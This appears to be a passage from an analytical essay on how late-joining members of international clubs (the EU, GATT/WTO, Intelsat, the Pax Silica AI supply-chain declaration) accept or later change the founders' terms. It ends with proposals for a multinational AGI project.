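Hungary also shows how a government can obey a ruling without undoing the damage. It lowered the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which forced many of them out. The EU's court ruled that this broke the law on age discrimination. Hungary changed the rule, but it compensated the judges rather than giving them all their posts back. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds, a step that doesn't require unanimity. A year later, after Hungary had passed new laws on the courts, the Commission released about €10 billion of other money it had been withholding. The European Parliament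 considered the reforms inadequate and sued the Commission over the release.

In Poland, an EU court order in 2018 returned Supreme Court judges to their posts, but the government kept most of its other changes to the courts. As in Slovakia in 1998, a change of government did more than outside pressure on the old one. Voters replaced the Polish government in October 2023, and the following May the Commission ended the procedure that could have suspended Poland's EU voting rights, relying partly on a reform plan that Poland had not yet turned into law.

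### Motives, sequence and the choice of cases

Case studies can sometimes show why a particular government gave way, which statistics on accession terms can't. When the EU made the start of membership talks depend on the capture of Ante Gotovina, a general suspected of war crimes, Croatia cooperated with the international tribunal that wanted him. When the EU told Serbia in 2011 that it could not progress toward membership without a dialogue with Kosovo, Serbia complied, and the Commission soon recommended it for candidate status. Both demands were politically difficult, and both governments acted soon after the EU tied a specific reward to meeting them.

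Researchers usually study cases like these because something dramatic happened. Schimmelfennig and colleagues chose countries that had all violated liberal norms, so we can learn little from their results about governments that complied quietly. It is also hard to measure how much a government would lose politically by complying without relying on whether it complied. A researcher who knows that Mečiar refused can easily conclude that he had a lot to lose, and if his refusal counts as evidence of that, no case could disprove the model.

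Governments that wanted the reforms anyway are a further problem for the model. It originally assumed that meeting EU conditions always meant giving something up, because otherwise a government would already have met them. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier later dropped this assumption, since a government may use the EU's demands to overcome opponents at home, as the AKP did and as China's leaders may have done with the WTO. In the published version of their reassessment, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Sedelmeier, 2019), they also admit that the model's conditions are very abstract and that it assumes favourable circumstances without spelling them out.

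North Macedonia may soon provide a better test than most older cases of whether candidates hold out because they doubt the EU's promise or because complying is unpopular at home. Jutarnji list's *Jedna rečenica u ustavu, šest godina blokade* (2026) describes the minority plan as a test of trust that comes before the amendment and the first cluster. If Bulgaria accepts the plan, the EU's promise will become more believable while the amendment stays about as unpopular. The main obstacle was probably doubt about the promise if Mickoski then puts the amendment to parliament, and probably its unpopularity if he finds another reason to wait.

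## What late members have changed after joining

North Macedonia can only comply or wait, because a candidate has no vote. Once they were members and could vote, several countries that had joined on terms set by others won changes to the club's rules or spending. The table lists the best-known cases and one near-failure. For the former colonies, it counts years from 1957, when Ghana joined the GATT.

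| Latecomer | What it accepted | What changed later | Years after joining | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1973 | The acquis, including farm and fishing policies it had no part in making | A lasting budget rebate, 1984 | 11 | A veto over new revenue |
| Greece, 1981 | The acquis | Aid for Mediterranean regions, 1985 | 4 | A veto over Spain and Portugal's entry |
| Spain and Portugal, 1986 | The acquis, with delays to some benefits | Larger regional funds, 1988, and a new Cohesion Fund, 1992 | 2 and 6 | Votes on treaty changes, and allies |
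| Former colonies, from 1957 | The GATT's general rules, with almost no commitments of their own | Part IV, 1965, and the Enabling Clause, 1979 | 8 and 22 | Numbers, and a rival forum |
| China, 2001 | Many special duties and lost protections | Easier draft terms in the Doha talks, 2008, which never took effect | 7 | A growing market |
| Poland, 2004 | The acquis, with delays to some benefits | A delay to new voting rules, 2007 | 3 | A veto over a new treaty |

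### Britain's rebate

The European Community spent most of its budget on farm subsidies. Britain had a small farm sector, so it paid in a lot and got little back. In Dublin in 1979, Margaret Thatcher asked for a £1 billion rebate and turned down an offer of £350 million, as Elsom recounts in a history of the rebate. The other members agreed to temporary refunds the following year, but by 1984 the dispute had been "gradually paralysing the Community" for five years, according to the published record of the European Council (1984), the meeting of national leaders.

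Britain's obstruction had produced only temporary payments while the Community could manage on its existing revenue. Then the money began to run out, and raising the 1% ceiling on the Community's revenue from value-added tax (VAT) required every government's consent. At Fontainebleau in June 1984, Thatcher accepted a ceiling of 1.4% and got the rebate in return.

From 1985, Britain would get back 66% of the gap between its VAT payments and what it received from the budget. If it paid 3 billion in VAT and received 1.5 billion, the rebate would be 0.99 billion. Customs duties and farm levies didn't count towards the gap. The other members shared the cost, but Germany paid two thirds of its normal share. The leaders tied the rebate to the new VAT ceiling, so nobody could end one without reopening the other.

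Jacques Attali, an adviser to the French president, later claimed that Thatcher had asked for 90% and then given in, close to tears. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Margaret Thatcher's Fontainebleau Memoir* disputes this. The foundation is hardly neutral, but it cites British briefing papers in which about 70% was the most Britain hoped for, and a separate Foreign Office record that supports Thatcher's account. The leaders argued in full session over the last percentage point, which was worth roughly 16 million European currency units a year on 1983 figures.

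The deal also established the principle that any member paying too much relative to its prosperity could get a correction, which later benefited Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden. But Britain did not change the farm policy that had caused the problem. The Spectator complained at the time that Thatcher had "passed up the only chance of real change" by agreeing to more revenue. The criticism is partly fair, but a refund was much easier to get than a new farm policy because other governments could pay it without upsetting their own farmers.

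### Regional funds for Spain and Portugal

Greece, then a recent member, won aid by threatening to veto the entry of Spain and Portugal, which it feared would hurt its economy. CVCE's *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2088/85 concerning the integrated Mediterranean programmes* (1985) describes the aid scheme that the members created in response, which also compensated parts of Italy and France.

Spain joined the European Communities in 1986 after eight years of talks and had to put 800 existing directives into national law. In its first year it received barely more from the budget than it paid in. In February 1988 the members agreed to double the structural funds, which support poorer regions, by 1993. Moreno Juste's *Spain and the European Communities (1986–1992)* credits Spanish pressure for the increase.

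But the Commission also wanted what Spain was asking for. Its president, Jacques Delors, argued that growth and help for poorer regions belonged together, according to *The European Commission 1986-2000*. The richer members wanted a single market, and the Commission had accepted that poorer countries would need money to adapt to it. The funds might well have grown without Spain, though perhaps by less.

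The evidence of Spanish influence is stronger for the Cohesion Fund. According to *Spanish membership of the European Union revisited*, Spain agreed in the Maastricht Treaty talks to meet the economic conditions for joining the single currency in return for the promise of a new fund. Only countries with a national product below 90% of the Community average qualified, which meant Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland. The Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, then secured generous funding for it at the Edinburgh summit in December 1992.

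Spain could have blocked the treaty, since every member had to approve it, but much of its influence came from helping other governments. Germany was grateful that González was one of the first European leaders to support reunification, while Britain and France hesitated. Spain also joined the exchange-rate mechanism in 1989 despite its finance minister's doubts. Portugal received money from the same funds, but in these histories Spain gets most of the credit for the bargaining.

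Besides changing the budget, Spain got its own proposal into the founding treaties less than six years after joining. In May 1990 González began to argue for a European citizenship, with rights to move and live anywhere in the Community, and the Maastricht Treaty created one. The idea suited Spain because about 600,000 Spaniards lived in other member states, while 150,000 citizens of those states lived in Spain.

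Spain has received more than €150 billion in cohesion money over 40 years, according to European Newsroom. This was a large gain for Spain, and the other members could afford it. Even after the increases, the structural and cohesion funds together came to less than half a percent of the EU's combined national product.

### Former colonies and the GATT

Former colonies could join the GATT without negotiation, and by the late 1960s developing countries made up most of its membership. They couldn't rely on outvoting the rich members, because the GATT usually worked by consensus and no vote could make the United States open its market. But they also had a majority in the United Nations, and in 1964 they used it to create a rival forum, the UN Conference on Trade and Development. Western governments wanted to keep trade policy in the GATT, and during the Cold War they also wanted good relations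 with these countries.

In 1965 the members agreed to add Part IV to the GATT. In it, the rich members declared that they "do not expect reciprocity" when they cut tariffs on poor countries' goods. India could therefore benefit from an American tariff cut without cutting its own tariffs. Most of Part IV's other promises applied only "to the fullest extent possible", so a poor country had little chance of enforcing them.

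The Enabling Clause of 1979 had more practical effect. The most-favoured-nation rule would normally prevent the United States from charging Brazil a lower tariff than Japan. A ten-year waiver had allowed such preferences since 1971, and the clause made the permission permanent. It also let developing countries form trade agreements among themselves on easier conditions. In return, rich members added the expectation that developing countries would accept more obligations as their economies grew.

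Rose found little evidence that GATT membership increased trade, but did find a strong effect from these preferences. But rich countries chose which countries and goods to include, so some of the extra trade might have happened anyway. They also left out many of the goods that poor countries were best at making. The American scheme excluded most clothing and many shoes, and from 1974 rich countries limited textile imports through a separate system of quotas that lasted three decades. Rich countries could also withdraw the preferences, as the United States did for South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore in 1989 and for India in 2019.

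The exemption from reciprocity may even have hurt the countries it was meant to help. If India doesn't have to cut its tariffs, American exporters gain nothing from a deal with India and have no reason to lobby for lower American tariffs on Indian shirts. Indian consumers also keep paying higher prices because of their own country's tariffs. Part IV probably did very little for trade, while the preferences helped some exporters, mainly in goods that rich countries didn't mind importing.

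These countries had accepted almost no conditions to join, and they changed the general rules more than China has. So a country can gain influence later without accepting heavy terms at entry, and accepting such terms doesn't secure that influence. But these countries mostly won exemptions for themselves and permission for rich countries to be generous, not the power to make rich countries open their markets.

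### China in the WTO

In the Doha Round, the trade talks that WTO members launched in 2001, China cited its harsh accession terms to argue that "recently acceded members" had already made larger commitments than most others and should not have to make new ones so soon. Gao finds that the major members were sympathetic at first and asked little of China. Draft terms from 2008 would have given China extra years to phase in industrial tariff cuts. But the members never completed the round, so neither the cuts nor the extra time took effect.

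As China's exports grew, other members stopped treating it as a newcomer. In 2006 it joined an inner group of negotiators with the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. In July 2008, after India refused to give up special protection for its farmers, the United States asked China for further concessions on farm and industrial goods. China had accepted rules written for it alone when it joined less than seven years earlier, but it now had enough standing to refuse. It did so partly because nobody had asked the same of India or Brazil.

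China could also delay agreements among smaller groups of members. Talks on abolishing tariffs on more information-technology products stopped in 2013 because China wanted to leave out more than a hundred of them. A deal without such a large producer would have been worth much less, so the others waited and agreed on a shorter list in 2015.

China also used the WTO's courts. By August 2021 it had brought 22 disputes and defended itself in 47, according to Gao and colleagues. In 2011 it narrowed one of its special terms, section 15 of its accession protocol, which let investigators disregard Chinese prices. The EU had set anti-dumping duties on steel fasteners by assuming that the state controlled Chinese exporters unless they proved otherwise. The Appellate Body ruled that section 15 did not justify this assumption.

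Removing section 15 was much harder. China couldn't do it by a vote, because the countries that benefited from the clause would have had to agree. Instead it asked other governments one by one to recognise it as a market economy, sometimes as part of a free trade agreement, and by 2016 more than 80 had done so. But after fifteen years of trying, and despite having one of the world's largest markets, China had not persuaded the members that mattered most, the United States and the EU. Its case against the EU lapsed.

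Litigation has since become less useful because the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until it stopped functioning around 2020. A single founding member thus took away much of the access to WTO courts that China had gained by joining.

China's compliance has been mixed. It reformed many laws, and Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, gave it an "A+" in 2011. Up to 2020, WTO arbitrators had never authorised retaliation against China for ignoring a ruling, though they had made 18 such decisions against the United States. But China didn't report its central government's subsidies until 2006, more than four years after joining, or its local governments' subsidies until 2016, and other members could hardly challenge subsidies they didn't know about. The United States, the EU and Japan also complain that the existing rules don't deal adequately with China's state-owned firms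 and subsidies, so full compliance would not resolve their complaint.

China's most ambitious attempt to write a new rule concerned foreign investment. In 2016 it proposed talks on making investment procedures simpler and more transparent, a subject that WTO members had been unable to discuss for decades. Seventy members backed the idea in 2017, and 105 were taking part by the end of 2020. By February 2024 they had a finished text and more than 120 supporters, but India and South Africa blocked its addition to the WTO's agreements under the consensus rule, which also protects China from new obligations.

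### China's position in the reform talks

In September 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced that China would not seek new "special and differential treatment" in current or future WTO negotiations. The term covers the extra time, lighter obligations and other help that WTO agreements give developing countries. China kept its rights under existing agreements and its status as a developing country, according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025).

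Lenk (*China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*) thinks China gave up a tactical advantage and hoped to reduce Western criticism without losing its allies among poorer countries. Lenk notes that people disagree about how much claims to special treatment affected earlier negotiations. China had already lost many of these privileges when it joined, so the sacrifice was probably small.

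A year later China was still defending other countries' right to the same treatment. At a WTO meeting in September 2026, its ambassador, Li Yongjie, opposed using "objective criteria" to decide which developing countries qualify. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Brazil, India, Pakistan, Indonesia and the African Group agreed that simple numerical tests could not measure their needs. In October, Li argued that reform must preserve most-favoured-nation treatment without new exceptions, and should not try to restore old patterns of trade. Xinhua listed several groups of developing countries in support. It mentioned no critics in either case, so its reports are better evidence of China's position than of how much support that position has.

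China is defending most-favoured-nation treatment, a founding rule of the club. The rule benefits China as a large exporter that others would like to single out, and China has already faced exceptions to it under its own accession terms. In the October talks, members disagreed about whether to revisit existing rules at all, according to the WTO (2026).

No member has gained much from the reform talks so far. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful result on reform, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), although members broadly agree that they should keep making decisions by consensus. The next conference is due in 2028, and Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes the members as "treading water" until political conditions allow real progress. China can help block changes it dislikes, but there is little sign that it can get the changes it wants.

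### Attempts that failed

Poland tried to change the EU's voting rules three years after it joined. It had entered with almost as many Council votes as Germany, but a planned treaty would give more weight to population. Germany had about 82 million people to Poland's 38 million. Poland proposed weighting votes by the square root of each country's population instead, which would have made Germany's weight about 1.5 times Poland's (√82/√38) rather than 2.2 times.

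At a summit in June 2007, Poland threatened to veto the treaty, and Germany threatened to open the treaty talks without Poland. Poland gave up the square-root formula and settled for a delay to the new voting system. The new system started in 2014, and until 2017 any member could ask for a vote under the old one.

Poland had a veto, as Britain had in 1984, but its demand was harder to grant. The other members could share the cost of a rebate, while extra voting weight for Poland would have permanently reduced the influence of larger countries. Britain met similar resistance in 2016, when David Cameron asked for a four-year ban on in-work benefits for new EU migrants. The other governments offered a temporary restriction but would not change the principle of free movement, and the offer lapsed when British voters chose to leave.

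There must be many more failures than these. Historians write about summits where something happened, and a minister who drops a hopeless demand after a few phone calls leaves little record. The well-known cases also mostly involve large countries. Few of the 38 economies that joined the WTO under Article XII appear in such accounts, and small ones like Seychelles can't be expected to have China's influence. On the other hand, some influence is invisible because governments don't propose things they know a new member would block.

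### Why founders might restrict votes

Joining changes a country's bargaining position because a member with a veto can refuse a new decision and still keep what it has. In the earlier bargaining example, the newcomer joined for 82.5 and the incumbents had 132.5. Suppose a new decision would raise their combined total by 20. If the decision needs the newcomer's consent, an equal split gives each side 10, and the newcomer ends up with 92.5. If the incumbents can outvote the newcomer, they could keep the whole 20.

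In this example, the newcomer gains 10 from its veto and the incumbents lose 10. Incumbents who expect such a decision therefore have a reason to demand more at entry or to restrict the newcomer's vote, as the EU now proposes to do in serious cases of backsliding. The example also shows why Britain had to wait. A member can use its veto to win concessions only when the others want a new decision, and they didn't need one until the money ran short. Latecomers have a better opportunity if the founders agree in advance to renegotiate, as Intelsat's did.

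Late members' numbers and growing markets are harder for founders to control. An accession treaty can't easily stop a country from growing, and each poor country that joined the GATT was harmless by itself. China's extra duties may partly have been an attempt to deal with its expected growth in advance. If so, it only partly worked, since several of the protections expired and China's bargaining power kept increasing.

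Founders can also weaken everyone's veto, including their own. As Spain and Portugal joined, the Community was replacing unanimity with majority voting for most single-market laws. Another way to weaken a veto is to proceed without reluctant members. WTO members are now discussing how smaller groups could make agreements when consensus fails, and Germany threatened to start treaty talks without Poland. A latecomer's veto is much weaker if the others can form a new club inside the old one, because the latecomer then faces the same choice between joining and exclusion as it did before it became a member.

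## Two US-led technology clubs: Intelsat and Pax Silica

In 1964 the founders of Intelsat, a consortium that owned and managed a worldwide network of communications satellites, accepted rules that gave the United States control and agreed to negotiate new ones later. The founders were the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and many developing countries joined afterwards. Members put in capital and paid to use the network. In exchange they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the project's inventions and technical data. Comsat, a private company that the US government had created in 1962, managed the system.

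*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, recounts this history and proposes modelling an international AI project on Intelsat.

### Votes by expected traffic

A member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls. The founders also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share further.

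New members could join, but together they could never hold more than 17% of the votes. As they joined, each founder's share would shrink in the same proportion, to no less than 83% of its original size. Forethought says the American share started at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because 83% of 60.1 is 49.9. The usual figure for Comsat's original quota is 61%, and 83% of 61 is 50.6. So the starting share was probably 61%, and 60.1 may be 61.0 with two digits switched.

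| Share of votes | At the start | With newcomers at their limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| European founders | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| All later members | 0% | 17.0% |

If sixty countries had shared the 17%, they would have averaged less than 0.3% each.

On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the agreement of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to support the proposal. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The votes of Canada, Japan and Australia were then enough, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it for good.

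Newcomers would have changed these coalitions. If later members had reached their 17% limit and the thresholds had stayed the same, the three allies' share would have fallen to 7.1%, and they would have needed other members' support. The newcomers could never outvote the United States, but their 17% would have been more than enough to let it pass a major decision without any European vote. Members made most decisions unanimously, so the voting rules probably mattered most as a reminder of what would happen if they disagreed.

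### Why Europe signed

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but dropped the idea because they didn't have the technology. They decided instead to negotiate as a bloc for the best deal they could get. The United States had a large technical lead and controlled the launchers. Comsat had raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before anyone signed the agreement.

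This is close to a pure case of go-it-alone power. Washington even tried to weaken Europe's existing alternative to satellites. Telephone companies planned a large expansion of transatlantic cables by 1966, which could have made the satellites unprofitable. The US government pressed AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites to new cables wherever either would work. European countries also wanted to protect the cable and radio networks they had from their colonial days.

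But the United States needed some cooperation. Other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, and an international body in which every country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. The United States also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which a purely American system would have spoiled. It committed to making the project international before consulting any of its allies, and none had pressed it to do so. Europe's say over major decisions therefore owed as much to American aims as to European bargaining.

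American officials kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the founding talks because they expected demands for one vote per country and thought the Soviet Union might stall. They insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. They expected developing countries to accept American terms later without much trouble. As in the model by Aghion and colleagues, the countries that negotiated last faced a deal others had already made.

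### The 1973 terms

All sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. European governments accepted American control for the time being in exchange for a commitment to negotiate permanent rules. The Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

The 1964 agreement obliged the United States to convene these talks. It also set some principles for the result, including that any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join and that every party would have a part in deciding policy. The talks began in February 1969 and lasted more than two years. A compromise from Japan and Australia became the basis for the draft, and delegates agreed on the text in May 1971. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, once two thirds of the members had signed.

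| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 61%, never below half | At most 40%, whatever its usage |
| Management | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Regional satellite systems | Forbidden | Possible, through a set procedure |
| Equal votes for every country | None | In an assembly of member governments |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could no longer win a weighted vote by itself, but it could still block any decision that needed more than 60%.

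Latecomers benefited from this change but didn't cause it. Europe had obtained the promise in 1964, when it was at its weakest, by asking for later rather than immediate influence. That was probably the easiest concession for the United States to make, since it cared most about the first few decisions.

The most important of these was the type of satellite. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and work with simpler stations, because they could serve poor countries and the American military. It got its way under the interim rules. By 1969, when talks on the permanent rules began, the satellites already covered every inhabited continent, so other members gained votes over a system whose basic design they could no longer easily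 change.

### What later members gained, and the rivals

Later members had no say over the choice of satellite, but it suited many of them because AT&T's planned network would mainly have served traffic between America and Europe. Poorer members also benefited from a rule against price discrimination. When competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where they would otherwise have been much higher. The 1973 rules gave these countries an equal vote in the assembly. Poorer members got much of this because the United States wanted their goodwill in the Cold War. After the Cold War, rich members lost interest in supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

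The Soviet Union's network, Intersputnik, made almost no difference to these terms. It started only in 1971, the year Intelsat's members finished negotiating, and it stayed tiny. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, so the Soviet Union had little commercial reason to build an international system. American fear of Soviet influence in poor countries helped those countries, but they couldn't credibly threaten to buy telephone service from Moscow instead.

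Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. Serious competition came later, mostly from its own members. Domestic systems appeared in the 1970s, regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat followed in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. The 1973 rule allowing regional systems mattered more than it might have seemed at the time, because it let members legally build an alternative once they had the technology. The old rules would have made them choose between their own system and Intelsat's.

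### Who signed Pax Silica, and when

Unlike Intelsat, Pax Silica has no voting rules. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to make AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, less dependent on China. Governments join by signing a short declaration. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the European Commission has confirmed the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding.

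Sources disagree about which countries founded Pax Silica. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine founders, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). But according to MeriTalk, Qatar became the eighth signatory on 12 January 2026, and the State Department named the six countries that had already signed alongside the United States. The Netherlands and the UAE were not among them. They took part in the December summit but signed later, which probably explains the disagreement.

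| Date | New signatories of the declaration |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| February 2026 | India |
| By June 2026 | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden |
| Late June 2026 | European Commission (for the EU), Argentina, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands |

The 21 names in the table match the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but the full number is higher. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology policy think tank, counts 25 signatories by August. Chile and Panama probably account for two of the other four, because Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, had announced that they would join in the same week in June. The State Department first spoke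 of nine new parties that week, but the list it published the next day had ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Some reports mistakenly give Pax Silica 35 members. At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement that favours economic growth over strict regulation of AI, and some of them had not signed the Pax Silica declaration.

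Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD had guest status in December, and the EU has since signed. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. If the 24 countries and the EU are the 25 signatories in ITIF's count, Taiwan takes part without having signed. Taiwan is home to TSMC, whose chip factories are currently irreplaceable for advanced AI, so its guest status probably reflects its diplomatic isolation more than any lack of bargaining power.

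### The same text for early and late signatories

Late signatories, including India and the EU, appear to have accepted the founders' December text without changes. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes that text. The *Pax Silica Declaration* carried on the Lithuanian government's website in September 2026, after the June signings, has the same wording.

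The founders may have had more influence. A tougher version of the declaration also circulated in December, and NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints it as the complete text.

| Subject | Text published by Japan and Lithuania | Text reprinted by NE Global |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership | No mention | Recalls President Trump's call for the United States to lead |
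| Dependencies to reduce | "excessive" | "coercive" |
| Overcapacity | No cause given | "state-backed" |
| Threats to sensitive technology | "undue access, influence, or control" | The same, "by countries or entities of concern" |
| Information networks | Build trusted ones | Build "only" trusted ones, free from the control of such countries |

Neither version names China, but the second points to it much more clearly. The origin of this tougher version is unclear. If it was an American draft, Japan or another founder had the language softened before signing, an opportunity that countries joining later did not have. But the State Department might have prepared the two versions for different audiences, in which case the difference doesn't show that any founder won a concession.

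Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) credits the UAE with joining early and helping to shape rules on supply chains and trusted AI "before they’re locked in". The UAE can't have done this through the declaration, whose text was already fixed when it signed. It did propose a system for verifying where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The proposal gives the UAE some influence, but it is also an offer to accept monitoring. The UAE badly wants American chips, and the US government worries that China could get hold of them. Volunteering for inspection in order to buy the chips is therefore something like accepting an accession term, even if no accession document records it.

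### India's two months outside

India's absence from the December summit caused an argument at home. The opposition Congress party said membership would have benefited India, and blamed the exclusion on worsening relations between President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi. India signed in February 2026, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting in New Delhi. Bhandari (2026) writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that people had expected India to join, but not so soon.

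The domestic criticism fits Baldwin's domino theory, in which the fear of being left out pushes a government to apply. But the criticism came from the opposition, and opposition parties criticise governments for many things. The critics also objected more to India's absence from the group than to any particular sentence it might have changed. India missed the drafting, but the result contained no obligations that it would obviously have wanted to remove. Its two-month absence seems to have harmed it very little, at least formally, and it was back among the leading members by November.

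The Netherlands is a more interesting latecomer because the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that chipmakers can't currently replace, so a Dutch refusal would have hurt the United States. In the simple bargaining model, such a country should get better terms, but the Netherlands waited until June and signed the standard text. It may have won a concession that doesn't appear in the declaration, for example on export controls for ASML's machines. Or it may not have asked for one, because signing didn't commit it to anything.

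### What members were promised

The declaration entitles members to very little. The signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", and this access covers the full range of AI technology. They don't specify which chips or models they will provide, how many, at what price or by when, and they don't define a trusted partner. By contrast, an Intelsat member that paid its share had a right to satellite service and technical data.

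American officials will offer signatories "concierge" services for buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. But foreign firms appear to be ineligible to join the groups of companies that supply complete AI packages under a related American export programme, which makes the partnership less attractive to them. ORF America supports the aims of Pax Silica but found that it had not yet produced clear, practical partnerships between governments and companies. It urged members to announce some by the first anniversary of Pax Silica in December 2026.

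Some members may also have to host large projects that their citizens don't want. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. The declaration doesn't mention the hub, though it may be the most controversial consequence of membership for the Philippines.

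France, one of Pax Silica's strongest European critics, called it an attempt to "colonize Europe" and argued that it conflicted with the EU's aim of depending less on foreign technology, according to the Euronews report that Tao summarises. Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting European objections, but France's absence from the published lists of members fits the report. The European Commission, by contrast, expects the partnership to create new opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU, so the declaration formally covers France, although France didn't sign it itself.

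### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a second and more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. These are the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, which joined in January and February. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", so those three had apparently become founders in less than a year. None of the countries that joined later signed that day.

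The first declaration had already mentioned protecting "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure" but didn't define either. The new one does, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capacity that could give hostile actors a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national rules on protecting both, and propose five working groups:

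- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- secure hubs for those supply chains; and
- security and resilience.

The State Department described the result as "a common baseline and a path to act on it". If the working groups agree on lists of restricted goods or suppliers, later members will face costly rules that the ten signatories had the first chance to write.

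European governments had complained before the meeting about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), an automated Chinese news report, states that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were still expected to sign later that week. If they signed without getting any changes, this would suggest that they valued membership more than their objections. The day after the signing, China's foreign ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" groupings in AI.

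### What a non-binding signature can show

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, whereas Seychelles took twenty years to join the WTO. This speed is very weak evidence of how much governments fear being left out of an American-led AI club, because signing requires so little of them.

Suppose signing the first declaration causes a government 1 unit of diplomatic trouble with China. A government that expects to gain 2 units by signing will sign, and so will one that expects to lose 50 by staying out. Nobody can tell from the signatures which government is which. If a later text would cause 30 units of trouble, only the second government will sign it. The San Francisco Declaration is probably somewhere in between, and the European objections suggest that it has enough drawbacks to make some governments hesitate. But a short delay is also weak evidence, because a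 government that intends to sign may hold out for a few weeks to see what it can get.

The signatures do show that the United States chose the wording, since early and late members accepted the same original text and the United States convened every important meeting. They also show how selective the United States can be. When the UAE signed, Helberg spoke of making "the choices about who we partner with" in rebuilding the world economy, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Signs Pax Silica Declaration*. An official promoting a new partnership would naturally call it sought-after, but the remark fits with India and others having to wait for an invitation.

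If Pax Silica's members are making large concessions, the evidence will be in export licences, investment agreements and conditions on the use of American chips, which are often bilateral and sometimes secret. Intelsat's terms are much easier to judge because its members put votes, payments and benefits in one agreement. For Pax Silica, the most useful comparison would be between two governments that want the same chips, one that has signed the San Francisco Declaration and one that has refused. If both can still buy the chips on similar terms, there is little pressure to join, even if many more governments sign.

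## How far late members of a single AGI project would accept its rules

Governments can sign the Pax Silica declaration without stopping any company from training AI, but members of a single AGI project would have to ban frontier AI development outside the project, including at home. No governments have negotiated such a project, so the closest equivalents to accession documents are a few researchers' proposals, most of which cover founders in more detail than countries that join later.

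### What the proposals offer later members

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility that alone could legally train advanced AI. They suggested banning all other training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic used to train a model. Members would deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not sign and to signatories that broke the ban. The United States and China might start the project with a few other countries, but they would promise early that every country could join.

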